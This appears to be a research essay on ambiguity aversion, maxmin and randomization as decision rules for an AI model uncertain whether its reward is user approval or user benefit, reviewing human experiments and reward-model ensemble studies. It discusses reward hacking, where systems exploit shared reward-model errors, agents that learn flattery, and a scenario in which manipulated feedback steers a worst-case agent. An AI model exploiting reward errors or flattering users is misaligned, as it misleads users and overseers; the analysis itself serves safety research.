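Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, points out that people can value a coin toss in two ways. Raiffa fixed the colour of the ball and averaged over the coin, which gives a one-half chance of winning whichever colour is drawn. One can instead fix the result of the coin and look at the bet that follows, which is on red from the unknown urn after heads and on black after tails. Both bets are ambiguous, so on this view the toss does not remove any ambiguity.

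In Saito's model, δ is the agent's degree of belief that randomizing removes the uncertainty. For a toss between A and B that gives A probability q, the score is

δ · (lowest value of the mixture) + (1 − δ) · (q · lowest value of A + (1 − q) · lowest value of B).

If every weighting is possible, praise and criticism each have a lowest value of 0, so the assistant's toss scores 4.74δ and beats the default only if δ exceeds about 0.84. If the weight on approval runs from 0.3 to 0.7, the toss scores 2.84 when δ is 0 and 4.74 when δ is 1, so the assistant tosses if δ exceeds about 0.61.

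The axioms behind maxmin assume Raiffa's order, in which the state of the world comes first and the lottery second. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, note that this order makes no difference under expected utility but rules out some plausible kinds of ambiguity-averse behaviour. Eichberger and Kelsey (1996), in *Uncertainty aversion and preference for randomisation*, studied people whose probabilities need not add up to one, as in Choquet expected utility. Such people may strictly prefer to randomize in the maxmin framework. In a framework like Savage's, where the result of the coin flip is part of the state, they are indifferent to randomizing unless they prefer one randomizing device to another with the same probabilities.

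A maxmin agent can still hedge by randomizing when the state includes the coin. If every distribution in the set combines some weighting with the same independent coin, the best mix still guarantees 4.74. The guarantee disappears if the set also allows the weighting to depend on how the coin lands. The set would then include a distribution under which benefit is the true reward whenever the coin selects praise, and approval is the true reward whenever it selects criticism. Combinations of this kind also made a set rectangular in the previous section.

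Such a distribution is implausible if the user already wanted either approval or benefit when the assistant tossed its coin. Raiffa's order is then the right one, and the hedge is real. The other order makes sense if the reward is settled only after the toss. For example, a user may not know what they want until they read the reply, or an overseer may choose the standard of evaluation after seeing it.

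The truth may lie between these cases. *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Ke and Zhang, 2020) proposes a model in which the agent believes that nature picks a set of distributions before the agent moves and one distribution from that set afterwards. Suppose nature first settles whether the weight on approval lies between 0.3 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 0.7, and picks the exact weight after the toss. In the lower range, praise is worth at least 3 and criticism at least 4.5. In the higher range, praise is worth at least 5 and criticism at least 2.7. The toss averages at least 3.79 in either range, so randomizing removes part of the ambiguity but not enough to beat the default.

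### Do people want the coin?

Ellsberg's questions don't test whether people would randomize. Saito notes that the questions fix the colour before people compare urns, so people can't toss a coin between colours. His model predicts that people will seem less averse to ambiguity when they can choose the colour. Suppose a bet pays 1, a person believes that between 30% and 70% of the balls are red, and δ is 0.5. They would give up 0.2 to swap a bet on a named colour for one on the known urn, but only 0.1 if they could choose the colour.

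In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) used two urns, one with 49 white and 51 red balls and the other with 100 green and yellow balls in an unknown mix. Participants could bet on white, green or yellow. Some could also have a third party toss a fair coin after the draw to choose between green and yellow. The coin option wins half the time whatever the mix, so it is always better than white, which wins 49% of the time.

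Some participants also watched short videos. One explained Raiffa's argument, and the other pointed out that after the coin lands, the chance of winning is again unknown. For participants without the coin option, the videos described an imaginary toss.

| Videos shown | Chose white, no coin offered | Chose white, coin offered | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 37% | 26% |
| Raiffa's argument | 27% | 29% | 67% |
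| The view after the toss | not tested | 41% | 41% |
| Both | 58% | 23% | 55% |

Most people did not choose the coin until someone explained it. After both videos, a majority took the coin if the experimenters would carry out its result, but a majority bet on white if they had to imagine the toss. This suggests that many people understood the hedge but did not trust themselves to carry it out. The evidence is limited because each group had only 44 to 60 people, and Kuzmics and colleagues decided only after seeing the data to compare the groups with and without the coin. Betting on white also lowered the chance of winning by only one percentage point, so some of the 23% who still chose it may not have cared about the difference. Since the toss always came after the draw, the experiment did not test whether people value an earlier toss less.

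Choosing a mixture doesn't prove that someone wants a hedge. *Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney, 2026) studied lotteries with known odds and found that fewer than 15% of observations fitted a genuine preference for mixing. In Dean and Ortoleva's model, from *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging*, a person who likes hedging can still prefer unknown odds to known ones, the opposite of Ellsberg's choices, because they distort known probabilities more than unknown ones. An agent that calculates V_i by ordinary averaging doesn't distort probabilities this way.

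### Agents that randomize

Randomizing is easy for an AI system. A language model already picks its words at random from a calculated distribution, and many other trained agents pick their actions the same way. The value V_i(π) averages over this randomness. A designer who trains such a system to maximize its lowest V_i(π) has therefore accepted Raiffa's argument, perhaps without noticing, and should expect the system to mix praise and criticism rather than give the default. If she instead takes the minimum for each output separately, praise and criticism each score 0, so randomizing between them also scores 0 and the system gives the default.

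The guarantee of 4.74 is an average over tosses, but each user gets only one reply. If benefit is the true reward, a user has a 47% chance of receiving praise that is worth nothing to them, and may sign a loan because of it. If the loan would cause severe and irreversible harm, the value of praise under benefit should be far below 0. With a value of −50, the best mix of praise and criticism guarantees only 1.3, and the maxmin agent returns to the default. A Bayesian whose weight on approval is between 5/9 and 0.9 also chooses the default.

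A designer might instead dislike the gamble itself, even if the values are accurate. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2016) give the example of a sure 1/3 alongside two opposite bets that each pay 1 or 0. No belief makes the sure amount the best choice for someone who cares only about the average payoff. They also state that applying a concave function to the payoffs can add to the options that are best under some belief, but never removes any. With a square root, the sure amount is worth 0.58 and beats both bets at even odds. If the assistant applies the square root to every final result, not to V_i, the default scores 2 and the best mix guarantees 1.54, so risk aversion alone restores the default.

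The number of tosses also matters. Suppose the same unknown reward applies to 1,000 users, and that reward is in fact approval. If the assistant tosses once for everyone, the average value per user is either 10 or 0. If it tosses separately for each user, the average will usually be within about 0.3 of 4.74. The maxmin rule ranks the two policies equally because they have the same V_i, although most designers would prefer one over the other.

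The agent may also refuse to accept the result. If the toss calls for praise, an agent that re-evaluates its options with every weighting allowed now values praise at 0, the default at 4 and another toss at 4.74, so it tosses again. As Kuzmics and colleagues note, this could go on forever, or the agent could give up and take the option it was trying to improve on. If the agent foresees that it will re-evaluate after each toss, the toss loses its value from the start. Saito cites a proof by Eichberger, Simon Grant and Kelsey that a dynamically consistent agent has no preference for randomizing.

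Committing to the plan solves this problem, as it did when evidence arrived. The infra-Bayesian update, which carries forward the value of the branch that did not occur, scores praise at 4.74 after the toss and the default at 1.9, so the agent accepts the result. A simpler method is to have the system draw a reply and send it in one step. But many systems review a draft before sending it and can then draw again. Users can also cause a redraw by asking for another reply. If everyone keeps asking until the assistant praises their plan, the policy is worth (10, 0), the same as always praising.

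## What experiments with learned rewards show

Each candidate's values in the examples so far were chosen for illustration. In practice, a developer has to learn them from human judgements, and the learned values contain errors that aren't represented in any decision rule's inputs. Between 2009 and 2011, Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier studied an early version of this problem, using minimax regret to plan when the rewards were only roughly known. Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023), in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, studied the same kind of problem using a rule that maximizes a weighted average of the mean return and a low percentile. They report that it beat four other rules, including a worst-case one, on both the mean and the percentiles. The other rules were also cautious, so the result doesn't show how much return is lost by using a cautious rule instead of plain averaging.

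### Ensembles and the errors they share

In language-model training, the candidates are usually an *ensemble*, a group of reward models trained for the same task. Two papers first posted in 2023 set the pattern for later tests. Thomas Coste and colleagues compared three rules that the multiplier formula connects: the mean of the scores, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. According to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, they used ensembles of three to ten models and found that the pessimistic rules reduced *reward hacking*, in which a system raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions for training and for *best-of-n* sampling, in which the system generates n responses and keeps the highest-scoring one.

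Eisenstein's group also found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because all the members can make the same mistake. Taking the minimum could even do worse than taking the mean when the ensemble was small or its members were too alike. Afrin and Shihab (2026) add in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the group's ensembles worked better when their members already differed before learning to predict preferences than when they diverged only during that training.

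Most ensembles are not very diverse. *RewardUQ* (2026) says their members typically differ in the random seed used in training, and sometimes in the training examples. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which models with small trainable additions throughout the network resisted reward hacking better than models that shared everything except a final layer. Such ensemble members are near-copies of one another, so they differ less than approval and benefit do as goals.

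Every rule discussed so far fails when the reward models share a mistake. Suppose five reward models estimate how much a reply benefits the user. All five score the default at 4. Praising the plan is really worth 0, but the people who supplied the training judgements liked friendly, confident replies, so the models score it at 6, 6.5, 7, 7.5 and 8. Praise then beats the default on both its mean score of 7 and its minimum of 6. Even the unanimity rule approves it, since every model scores it above the default.

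### Fewer bad training runs

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, tested a penalty on disagreement among an ensemble of ten reward models. They partly trained one model on about 50,000 pairs of responses, froze all but its final layer, and then trained ten versions of that layer in parallel. Although the ten models shared every other layer, the variance of their scores averaged more than 4 on four sets of benchmark responses. The gap between a preferred response and a rejected one also varied across models, so arbitrary baselines don't fully explain the disagreement.

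Ordinary training rewards a response y to a prompt x but charges the language model for making y more likely than it was at the start. The cautious version multiplies that charge by the variance σ² of the ten scores:

r(x, y) − σ²(x, y) · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where r is the mean score, π is the model in training and π₀ is the starting model. A response that divides the ensemble therefore needs a higher mean score before training makes it more common. The rule resembles Bewley's inertia, with the starting model as the status quo, except that a large enough reward can overcome it.

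Banerjee's group trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, eighty times with each method. They used a separate, larger reward model in place of the true reward.

| Result over 80 training runs | Ordinary training | Variance-weighted training |
|---|---|---|
| Average true score | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Variance of the score between runs | 0.076 | 0.012 |
| Runs no better than the starting model | 29% | 5% |

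The difference between the averages could be due to chance, so caution did not measurably worsen the average here. It did make results more reliable, which is valuable to a developer who can train only one or two models.

But it isn't clear that the benefit came from attending to disagreement. In the published algorithm, the ordinary method gives the penalty for moving away from the starting model a weight of 1, while the cautious method weights it by the variances, which were mostly above 3. The cautious method therefore generally kept the model closer to its starting point. Raising the ordinary method's penalty might have narrowed the spread just as well, and the comparison doesn't rule that out.

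Banerjee and colleagues ran six more comparisons with larger language models. A prompted AI system gave a range for how pleasing readers would find a text. The training reward was a random number from that range, and the true reward was its midpoint. The risk of ending up no better than the starting model fell in all six comparisons, by between 5 and 29 percentage points, and again the averages did not measurably change. The errors in this design cancel out on average, so it does not test the shared mistakes that worried Eisenstein's group. None of the seven comparisons included the minimum.

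### Mean, minimum and penalty on questions with known answers

Answers to arithmetic problems are either right or wrong, so checking them doesn't require a second model as judge. Afrin and Shihab had a very small language model write 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems. Five learned judges scored the answers, and six rules combined the scores to pick one answer per problem. Afrin and Shihab set up the rules on some of the problems and tested them on 120 others.

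| Rule | Correct picks out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| CARE, which tries to correct for influences the judges share | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Weights based on how the judges' errors vary together | 13 |

The mean and the minimum differed by one problem out of 120. The uncertainty around that difference runs from about 2 percentage points worse to 4 better, so the test did not show that pessimism helped or hurt. The differences among the six rules were much smaller than the number of correct answers each one missed. Their scores imply that 44 of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32, and no rule selected a correct answer for more than 13 of those problems.

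Averaging the scores of five judges picked correct answers more often than using a single judge, by 2.8 percentage points on average. It also reduced how much the winning answer's score overstated its quality. On this second measure, the weights based on joint errors did as well as the mean, while the minimum and the penalty did somewhat worse. These results come from one type of problem and a language model that was right only 3% of the time. A stronger model might give the rules more correct answers to choose from.

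Their theory explains why the choice of rule mattered so little. Suppose each of J judges makes errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The error of their mean then has variance

σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Adding judges shrinks the first term, but the second approaches ρσ². The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose mean would be equally accurate. In an earlier test with several families of reward models, four judges had an effective number of about 1.5. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the effective number above 1.8.

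The errors also matter more when the system chooses among more answers. If it keeps the highest-scoring of K answers, and the error in the judges' mean score has variance v, then under fairly standard conditions that answer's score overstates its quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, not counting any error that is the same for every answer. Going from one judge to the equivalent of 1.5 independent judges lowers this limit by only 18%.

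A developer can't detect the shared error from the scores alone. The five models that overrate praise would produce exactly the same scores, with the same disagreement, if praise really were worth about 7. Afrin and Shihab prove that adding any amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error changes nothing observable. Rules that penalize disagreement therefore respond only to the part of the error that averaging already reduces. A developer needs outside evidence of quality to find the shared error.

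Often that evidence is another learned model, which has errors of its own. If its errors are independent of the judges', they look like a mistake that all the judges share, and the effective number comes out too low. If it shares the judges' mistakes, the number comes out too high. The figure of 1.5 depends on such a model, so it could be off in either direction. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside models from different families and found that the models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. A rule could therefore look good or bad on open-ended prompts depending on which model a researcher treated as the truth. The test with GPT-2 and the regret experiment by Wang and colleagues have this problem, since each relied on a single larger model as judge.

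### How much caution to apply

Few of these tests vary the degree of caution. One exception is *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), which used one reward model and subtracted a penalty for unfamiliar responses. To detect these, the researchers trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. Where its predictions are poor, the response probably differs from the typical ones, and the reward model's score is less reliable. The system drew up to 512 answers to each school mathematics problem and kept the one with the highest adjusted score. The true reward was again whether the answer was correct.

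| Weight on the penalty | Best accuracy at any number of answers | Accuracy with 512 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reward model only) | 78.9% | 71.2% |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| 0.8 | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| 1 (penalty only) | 81.3% | 79.8% |

With no penalty, accuracy rose at first and then fell as the search found more wrong answers that the reward model scored highly. On these problems, the penalty prevented most of the fall and also raised peak accuracy. In one case, the reward model had ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th.

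However, in the last row of the table, where the weight is 1 and the reward model has no influence, accuracy is 8.6 points higher than when the reward model decides alone. On a harder set of reasoning problems from outside mathematics, with 512 answers, the penalty alone reached 22.1%, the combination 11.0% and the reward model 1.7%. The penalty was acting as a second reward that favoured ordinary, correctly formatted answers, and it worked better than the reward model on these tasks. These results aren't evidence that an agent should be cautious about a reward that is merely uncertain. The same penalty would lower the score of an unusual response even when that response is the best one.

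Yu and colleagues also tested a variant of the penalty that measured unfamiliarity using features from an untrained network. At a weight of 0.8, this poorly targeted penalty raised accuracy with 512 answers from 71.2% to 74.9%. But it lowered the best accuracy from 78.9% to 78.1%, so a developer who already knew how many answers to draw would have done better without it.

The weight in this test acts like 1/θ in the multiplier rule, but it applies to unfamiliarity rather than to disagreement between candidates. In their ensemble tests, neither Banerjee's group nor Afrin and Shihab measured how results change with the strength of the penalty, and neither tried alpha-maxmin or a minimum weight for each model. A designer choosing α, θ or the size of the set for an assistant therefore has almost no measurements to go on.

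New methods still use the full minimum. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) subtracts from each of several learned rewards its average score for the prompt, which removes the models' arbitrary baselines, and then takes the lowest result.

### A worst-case agent among traps

The clearest measurements of pessimism's benefits and drawbacks come from a much simpler setting, where the agent is uncertain about the environment and not the reward function. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans for the worst case and uses the infra-Bayesian update, which keeps it to its original plans. The agent repeatedly chooses between two options, called arms. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability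 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. A safe world has only these rewards. In a risky world, the arm with the higher chance of reward also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000 on each pull.

The worst-case agent doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky, but it uses ordinary probabilities for which arm gives more reward. The Bayesian agents in the table assign prior probabilities to both, and always choose the arm with the higher expected reward. Regret here is the expected reward an agent loses over a whole run, compared with one that knows which world it is in.

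| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Worst-case | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Worst-case | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

When most worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent with the right prior matched the worst-case agent, and one with a badly wrong prior did far worse. The agent with the wrong prior hardly improved when it explored by sampling from its beliefs, a common method, and still had a catastrophe in 64.5% of runs. When most worlds were safe, the worst-case agent's median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian's. It had no catastrophes, but the Bayesian had them in only 1.5% of runs.

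The regrets are consistent with runs of 100 choices in which each pull of the trapped arm has a 1% chance of setting off the trap. On those figures, one pull of the trapped arm loses 9.6 on average, and one pull of the worse arm in a safe world loses 0.4. The worst-case agent therefore typically tried the trapped arm once and then avoided it. In a typical safe world, it also tried the better arm only once and spent the other 99 choices on the worse one.

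The Bayesian agent did not need an accurate prior to avoid disaster. If it assigns probability q to the world being risky, the better-paying arm is worth 0.7 − 10q and the other is worth 0.3, so once it knows which arm is which, it avoids the trap whenever q is above 0.04. A designer could therefore get most of the protection by never letting the probability of danger fall below, for example, 5%. Her agent would also earn less in safe worlds, as the worst-case agent does, because it would avoid the better arm there too. The experiment thus supports taking an unlikely danger seriously more than it supports maxmin in particular.

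The agents in this experiment also see their reward after every choice, so even the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior has a chance to learn from its first loss of 1,000. An assistant that doesn't know whether approval or benefit is the true reward gets no such signal when it praises a flawed plan. It sees only that the user is pleased, which it would see under either reward.

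## Whether an artificial agent should be ambiguity averse

A designer who gives an agent a cautious rule copies an attitude that many people show towards Ellsberg's urns. If those people are making a mistake, the designer needs another reason for the rule.

### Is ambiguity aversion a human error?

People who avoid unknown odds may be mishandling odds that come in two stages. Yoram Halevy tested this in 2007 with four urns, each holding ten red or black balls. One held five of each colour, and another held an unknown mix. A random draw with known chances settled the mix in the other two. In one of these, every number of red balls from 0 to 10 was equally likely, and in the other the balls were either all red or all black. A bet on any of the three urns with known odds therefore had a one-half chance of winning. Participants named the lowest price at which they would sell a bet on each urn.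 Of the 23 people who priced the three known bets equally, 22 gave the unknown urn the same price. Of the other 119, 113 priced the unknown urn differently from the half-and-half urn.

Epstein objected that an agent using the smooth model stays cautious about an urn even after someone announces the probability of each possible mix of balls. Many of Halevy's participants did the same. Software can combine two stages of known odds into one, so it doesn't need a rule that compensates for failing to do so. But people may also dislike two-stage lotteries they understand, and in 2015 Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido found a substantially weaker link than Halevy had between ambiguity aversion and failing to combine the stages.

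Craig Fox and Amos Tversky suspected that people are averse to an unknown urn because they compare it with a known one. In 1995 they asked participants how much they would pay for a bet that won $100 if they guessed the colour of a ball. Participants who saw both urns offered about $24 for the known urn and $15 for the unknown one. Those who saw only one urn offered about $18, whichever it was. Fox and Tversky used the term *comparative ignorance* for this effect, in which an unknown urn is unattractive mainly when a better understood one is beside it. In later experiments, the gap shrank without a direct comparison but did not always vanish.

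In 2012, Ken Binmore, Lisa Stewart and Alex Voorhoeve varied the known odds until people were indifferent between known and unknown bets, then checked which theory predicted the results. The principle of insufficient reason, which treats unknown possibilities as equally likely, did better than maxmin and Hurwicz's criterion, and ambiguity aversion appeared only as a secondary effect. In *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), Dembo, Kariv and colleagues tested the full set of axioms behind subjective expected utility and found that people's choices were as consistent with the theory when the odds were unknown as when they were known. However, other models had more room to improve on expected utility when the odds were unknown, and people differed considerably from one another.

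People are usually averse to ambiguity when they have a moderate chance of winning something, but often not when the chance is small or when they might lose. A designer who mainly wants to prevent losses would therefore get little help from copying human attitudes.

These experiments help explain why people choose as they do, but not how a designed agent should choose. Even if people avoid the unknown urn because they are confused about two-stage odds, a designer may still have good reasons to make an agent avoid poorly understood actions. And if everyone were ambiguity averse, that alone would not justify building the attitude into a machine, since people share many mistakes.

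### Beliefs that the evidence cannot justify

Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler defended departures from Savage's theory in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (2009). They argued that rational beliefs should be supported by evidence as well as consistent with one another. Savage's axioms require only consistency. A person with no grounds for choosing one probability over another can satisfy the axioms by picking a number, but may then be claiming to know more than they do.

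Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) repeat an example of this kind of ignorance in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*. Someone is about to attend a talk that might explain the terms "Cydophines" and "Abordites", and we ask them how likely it is that Cydophines are also Abordites. They could answer 50%, but they could defend 20% or 80% about equally well.

An agent whose candidate rewards fit the training data equally well is in a similar position, though usually a less extreme one. Its designers know something about what people want from advice, which may rule out some weights even if it isn't enough to determine a single one.

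Limited computing power is another reason to use a set. An agent might be able to prove that a policy's expected value lies between 2 and 7 but not have time to calculate it exactly. Reporting the range would then be more accurate than reporting a number in the middle. More computing could narrow this range, but it could not show which of two rewards is true if both make the same predictions about the data.

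Both arguments support keeping a set of weightings, but neither shows that an agent should act on the worst one, which has no more evidence behind it than the others. Bewley's agent and a Hurwicz agent also use sets and can choose differently from a maxmin agent. A Bayesian can add that an agent can act on equal weights without claiming to know that they are right. A defender of maxmin therefore needs a separate reason for pessimism, such as the value of a guarantee.

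### Robustness as an alternative

In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agrees that ambiguity can justify departing from expected utility but thinks the rational response is to seek robustness, not to avoid ambiguity. He argues that the usual theories weaken one of Savage's axioms to permit Ellsberg's choices without explaining why those choices are a sensible response to missing evidence. A representation theorem, such as the one for maxmin, compactly describes a pattern of choices but cannot show that people have a good reason to follow it.

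Nehring starts from incomplete preferences, like Bewley, and asks how to choose among the options they leave unranked. His main example is a version of Pascal's wager with many jealous gods. A man called Blaise can live a secular life or follow one of several faiths. The evidence for each god is equally poor, and the payoffs are:

| Choice | The god of this faith exists | Another god exists | No god exists |
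|---|---|---|---|
| Secular life | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| This faith | 9 | −11 | −1 |

Compared with a secular life, following a faith gains 19 if its god exists and loses 1 otherwise, so it is better only if that god has a probability above 5%. If there are more than 20 faiths, their gods cannot all be that probable. Blaise has no reason to favour one faith, so choosing any of them would mean arbitrarily inflating the probability of its god. Choosing at random does not help, because with more than 20 faiths it has a lower expected value than a secular life whichever god exists, or if none does. Blaise concludes that he should live a secular life.

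This reasoning does not support the default in the original assistant example. Praise and criticism can both beat the default under the same weights, and a coin toss between them beats it under either reward.

The default has a stronger case if there are three equally supported candidates, each with its own bold reply worth 10 under that candidate and 0 under the others. A bold reply beats the default's sure 4 only if its candidate has a weight above 0.4, and three weights cannot all be that high. Choosing a bold reply at random is worth 3.33 on average under every candidate. Nehring's reasoning here favours the default, and the case for it strengthens as the number of such candidates increases.

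An agent that averages with equal weights reaches the same answer, since it values each bold reply at 3.33. Blaise would also choose a secular life if he divided his belief equally among more than 20 gods. A Bayesian can therefore accept Nehring's conclusion in these symmetrical cases without accepting his theory. The theories can give different answers when the evidence is lopsided or the available options change.

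Nehring treats robustness as a property of choosing an option from a particular set, rather than of the option itself. He therefore allows an agent's choices to depend on which options are available in ways that standard consistency conditions forbid. Suppose a filter removes two of the three bold replies. The agent no longer has to favour one bold reply arbitrarily over the others, so this argument against choosing the remaining one no longer applies. If choices must be consistent across different sets of options, Nehring instead derives a version of maxmin, which he calls a "semi-rational" response to ambiguity. A designer might prefer that consistency, because without it, whoever controls the filter could influence how the agent chooses among the remaining replies.

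### Reasons for caution that are specific to AI

#### Searching for the highest score

An agent that searches through many policies tends to find ones whose value it overestimates. Suppose the assistant can choose among 100 unfamiliar replies whose true values are normally distributed with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. A reward model scores them with independent, normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 2. The highest score will average about 9.6, but the reply that receives it will be worth only about 5.1 on average. An agent that trusts the scores will choose that reply over a familiar one that is reliably worth 6.

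A cautious agent could assume the lowest value within two standard deviations of each score. It would value the highest-scoring reply at 5.6 and choose the familiar one. A Bayesian who knew the two spreads would discount the score to 5.1 and make the same choice. But if the designer thought the errors had a standard deviation of only 0.5, the cautious agent would value the highest-scoring reply at 8.6 and the Bayesian at 8.5. Both would then choose it, even though it is the worse reply. In this example, estimating the errors correctly matters far more than choosing between the two rules.

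#### Rewards missing from the list

The true reward may not be among the candidates, but it would still match them on the training data. The agent therefore has a good reason to repeat behaviour that worked in training when a familiar situation recurs. It has a weaker reason to use that behaviour in a new situation where, for example, giving a user only general guidance might let them sign a ruinous loan.

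Maxmin takes the worst case over only the listed candidate reward functions, so the designer still has to add either a catch-all candidate or a penalty for unfamiliar actions. A Bayesian agent can use either one too.

#### Losses that cannot be undone

When an action is irreversible, waiting has value because the agent may learn something first. Suppose praise would lead the user to sign the loan today, while the default keeps the decision open until tomorrow. With probability p, the assistant will learn the true reward overnight and can then give the best reply, which is worth 10 or 9. Otherwise it will have only the 4 from the default. With equal weights and no loss from waiting, an averaging agent values the default at

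9.5p + 4(1 − p),

which exceeds the 5 it expects from praise once p is above about 0.18. So a modest chance of learning is enough to make this agent cautious, without any ambiguity aversion.

Waiting has no such advantage if the agent does not expect to learn. Either rule can then avoid disasters only if the designer knows roughly how bad they are. If a candidate reward scores a ruined business as only slightly bad, taking the minimum will not correct that error.

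#### Acting for other people

People sometimes accept gambles for themselves that a trustee should not take on their behalf. Users may also disagree about the weights. An assistant can justify its choice to each user if the option it chooses has a reasonable value under every user's weights. This is a better argument for maxmin than a general dislike of the unknown.

But the set of weightings then has to come from the users. If every user would put between 0.45 and 0.55 on approval, they would all expect more from either praise or criticism than from the default. A maxmin agent that allows every weighting would still choose the default, which none of them would want. A maxmin agent that uses only the users' range would choose praise. A Bayesian agent that knew each user's weights could act on those instead.

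### What caution gives up, and who can exploit it

An agent that follows a worst-case rule can also give up a great deal when the danger it guards against is absent, as Aryal and colleagues' agent did in mostly safe worlds. An unhelpful answer can harm someone who needed advice, so a designer cannot assume the cautious action is harmless.

Anyone who can add a candidate may be able to steer a worst-case agent. Suppose the developers limit all values to between −10 and 10, and someone manipulates the feedback so that the assistant adds a third candidate, which values criticism at 5 and both praise and the default at −10. If the assistant allows every weighting of the candidates and cannot randomize, the worst case is now −10 for praise and the default, and still 0 for criticism. The assistant therefore switches from the default to criticism, however implausible the new candidate is.

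An averaging agent that gives this candidate a weight of 0.01 and divides the rest equally among the others still praises the plan. It values praise at 4.85, criticism at about 4.5 and the default at about 3.9. This result depends as much on the limits on the values as on the small weight. If the new candidate could assign −1,000 to praise and the default, the averaging agent would also switch to criticism.

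The unanimity rule with inertia is harder to steer in a chosen direction, because an added candidate can only block departures from the default. If it blocks enough improvements, though, the assistant could still become useless. Maxmin with a small minimum weight for each established candidate offers no protection against added candidates unless the designer also sets a maximum weight for them.

### Separating the agent's beliefs from its rule

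The agent's beliefs should depend on the evidence about the candidate rewards, but its designers should choose its decision rule based on how the agent will behave across the situations it meets, including how often it will be wrong. A designer who accepts expected utility for her own decisions may therefore still build an agent that does not use it.

Suppose she must choose between an agent that always gives the default and an agent that picks praise or criticism according to its best guess about the reward. The two rewards are equally likely, and under each one the guessing agent picks the better of praise and criticism with probability q. A correct guess is worth 9.5 on average and a wrong one is worth 0. The guessing agent has the higher expected value if q is above about 0.42, which includes an agent that guesses at random (q = 0.5).

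If a wrong bold reply is worth −10, q must exceed about 0.72. The designer then has a good reason to install the cautious rule in an agent that is right 65% of the time. She might also install it under the original values if she expected the agent to guess wrong more often than right, perhaps because it learned from users who rewarded flattery. In both cases she reasons only from expected utility. If the agent could report its reliability accurately and choose when to guess, she might prefer to let it do that.

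A designer could also accept Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler's argument about beliefs and still choose averaging, because it is simple to test and predict. The agent could record that several weightings fit the evidence while using one of them to act. An overseer would then know that "50%" was a working assumption and not a measured frequency.

The same separation matters when an agent is cautious. At θ = 5, the multiplier agent evaluates praise as if approval had a weight of 0.12, and criticism as if that weight were about 0.86. It uses these weights only as steps in a calculation, and its reference weight stays at 0.5. If engineers built in the caution by changing the agent's stated beliefs, its answer to someone who asked how likely the user was to want approval would depend on which reply it was considering.

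Some evidence suggests that an AI system's stated beliefs can be compared with its choices. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked language models to estimate their chances of succeeding at tasks and to decide whether to accept contracts for them. The models' decisions came close to maximizing expected utility under their own estimates, and the researchers could infer each model's degree of risk aversion. However, the estimates were probabilities of succeeding at a task, not weights on different accounts of what counts as success.

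### Training agents to respond to ambiguity

Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to have agents learn their attitude toward ambiguity. They used *meta-learning*, in which an agent with memory trains on many related tasks and learns to adapt to new ones. Earlier work had shown that ordinary meta-learning produces agents that behave like Bayesians and treat unfamiliar situations as if they knew the odds.

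Grau-Moya and colleagues added an ensemble of other agents to the experience the agent learns from. They compare the ensemble to a committee whose members give similar advice in familiar situations and conflicting advice in new ones. The agent sees this advice and learns from the results how best to respond when the members disagree. The researchers report that agents trained this way became sensitive to ambiguity in simple decision problems.

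This gives designers an alternative to writing a worst-case rule by hand. An agent should learn to be cautious when the committee disagrees if its gambles in those cases went badly, and to gamble if they went well. A Bayesian could say that the agent treats disagreement as more evidence and has learned what usually follows it. Either way, the learned attitude will suit later situations only to the extent that they resemble the training ones.

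The method also relies on ambiguity shrinking as the agent learns. As the agents in the ensemble see more evidence, their predictions become more alike, until taking the minimum over them makes no difference. This is a sensible way for caution to fade when the agent is learning about the world. But an ensemble would show disagreement between candidate rewards only if its members had learned different candidates.

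### How language models choose between urns

Testing an existing system for ambiguity aversion is hard because risk aversion or pessimism can lead to the same choices. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe a choice between a box of marbles with known payoffs and a box whose blue marbles have unknown payoffs. An ambiguity-averse agent takes the known box, but so does a risk-averse Bayesian who thinks each blue marble is equally likely to pay −1, 0 or 1, since the boxes then have the same average payoff and only the known one is safe. A pessimistic belief about one colour can also explain a single choice. To rule that out, a tester has to swap the colours' payoffs and see whether the agent still avoids the unknown box.

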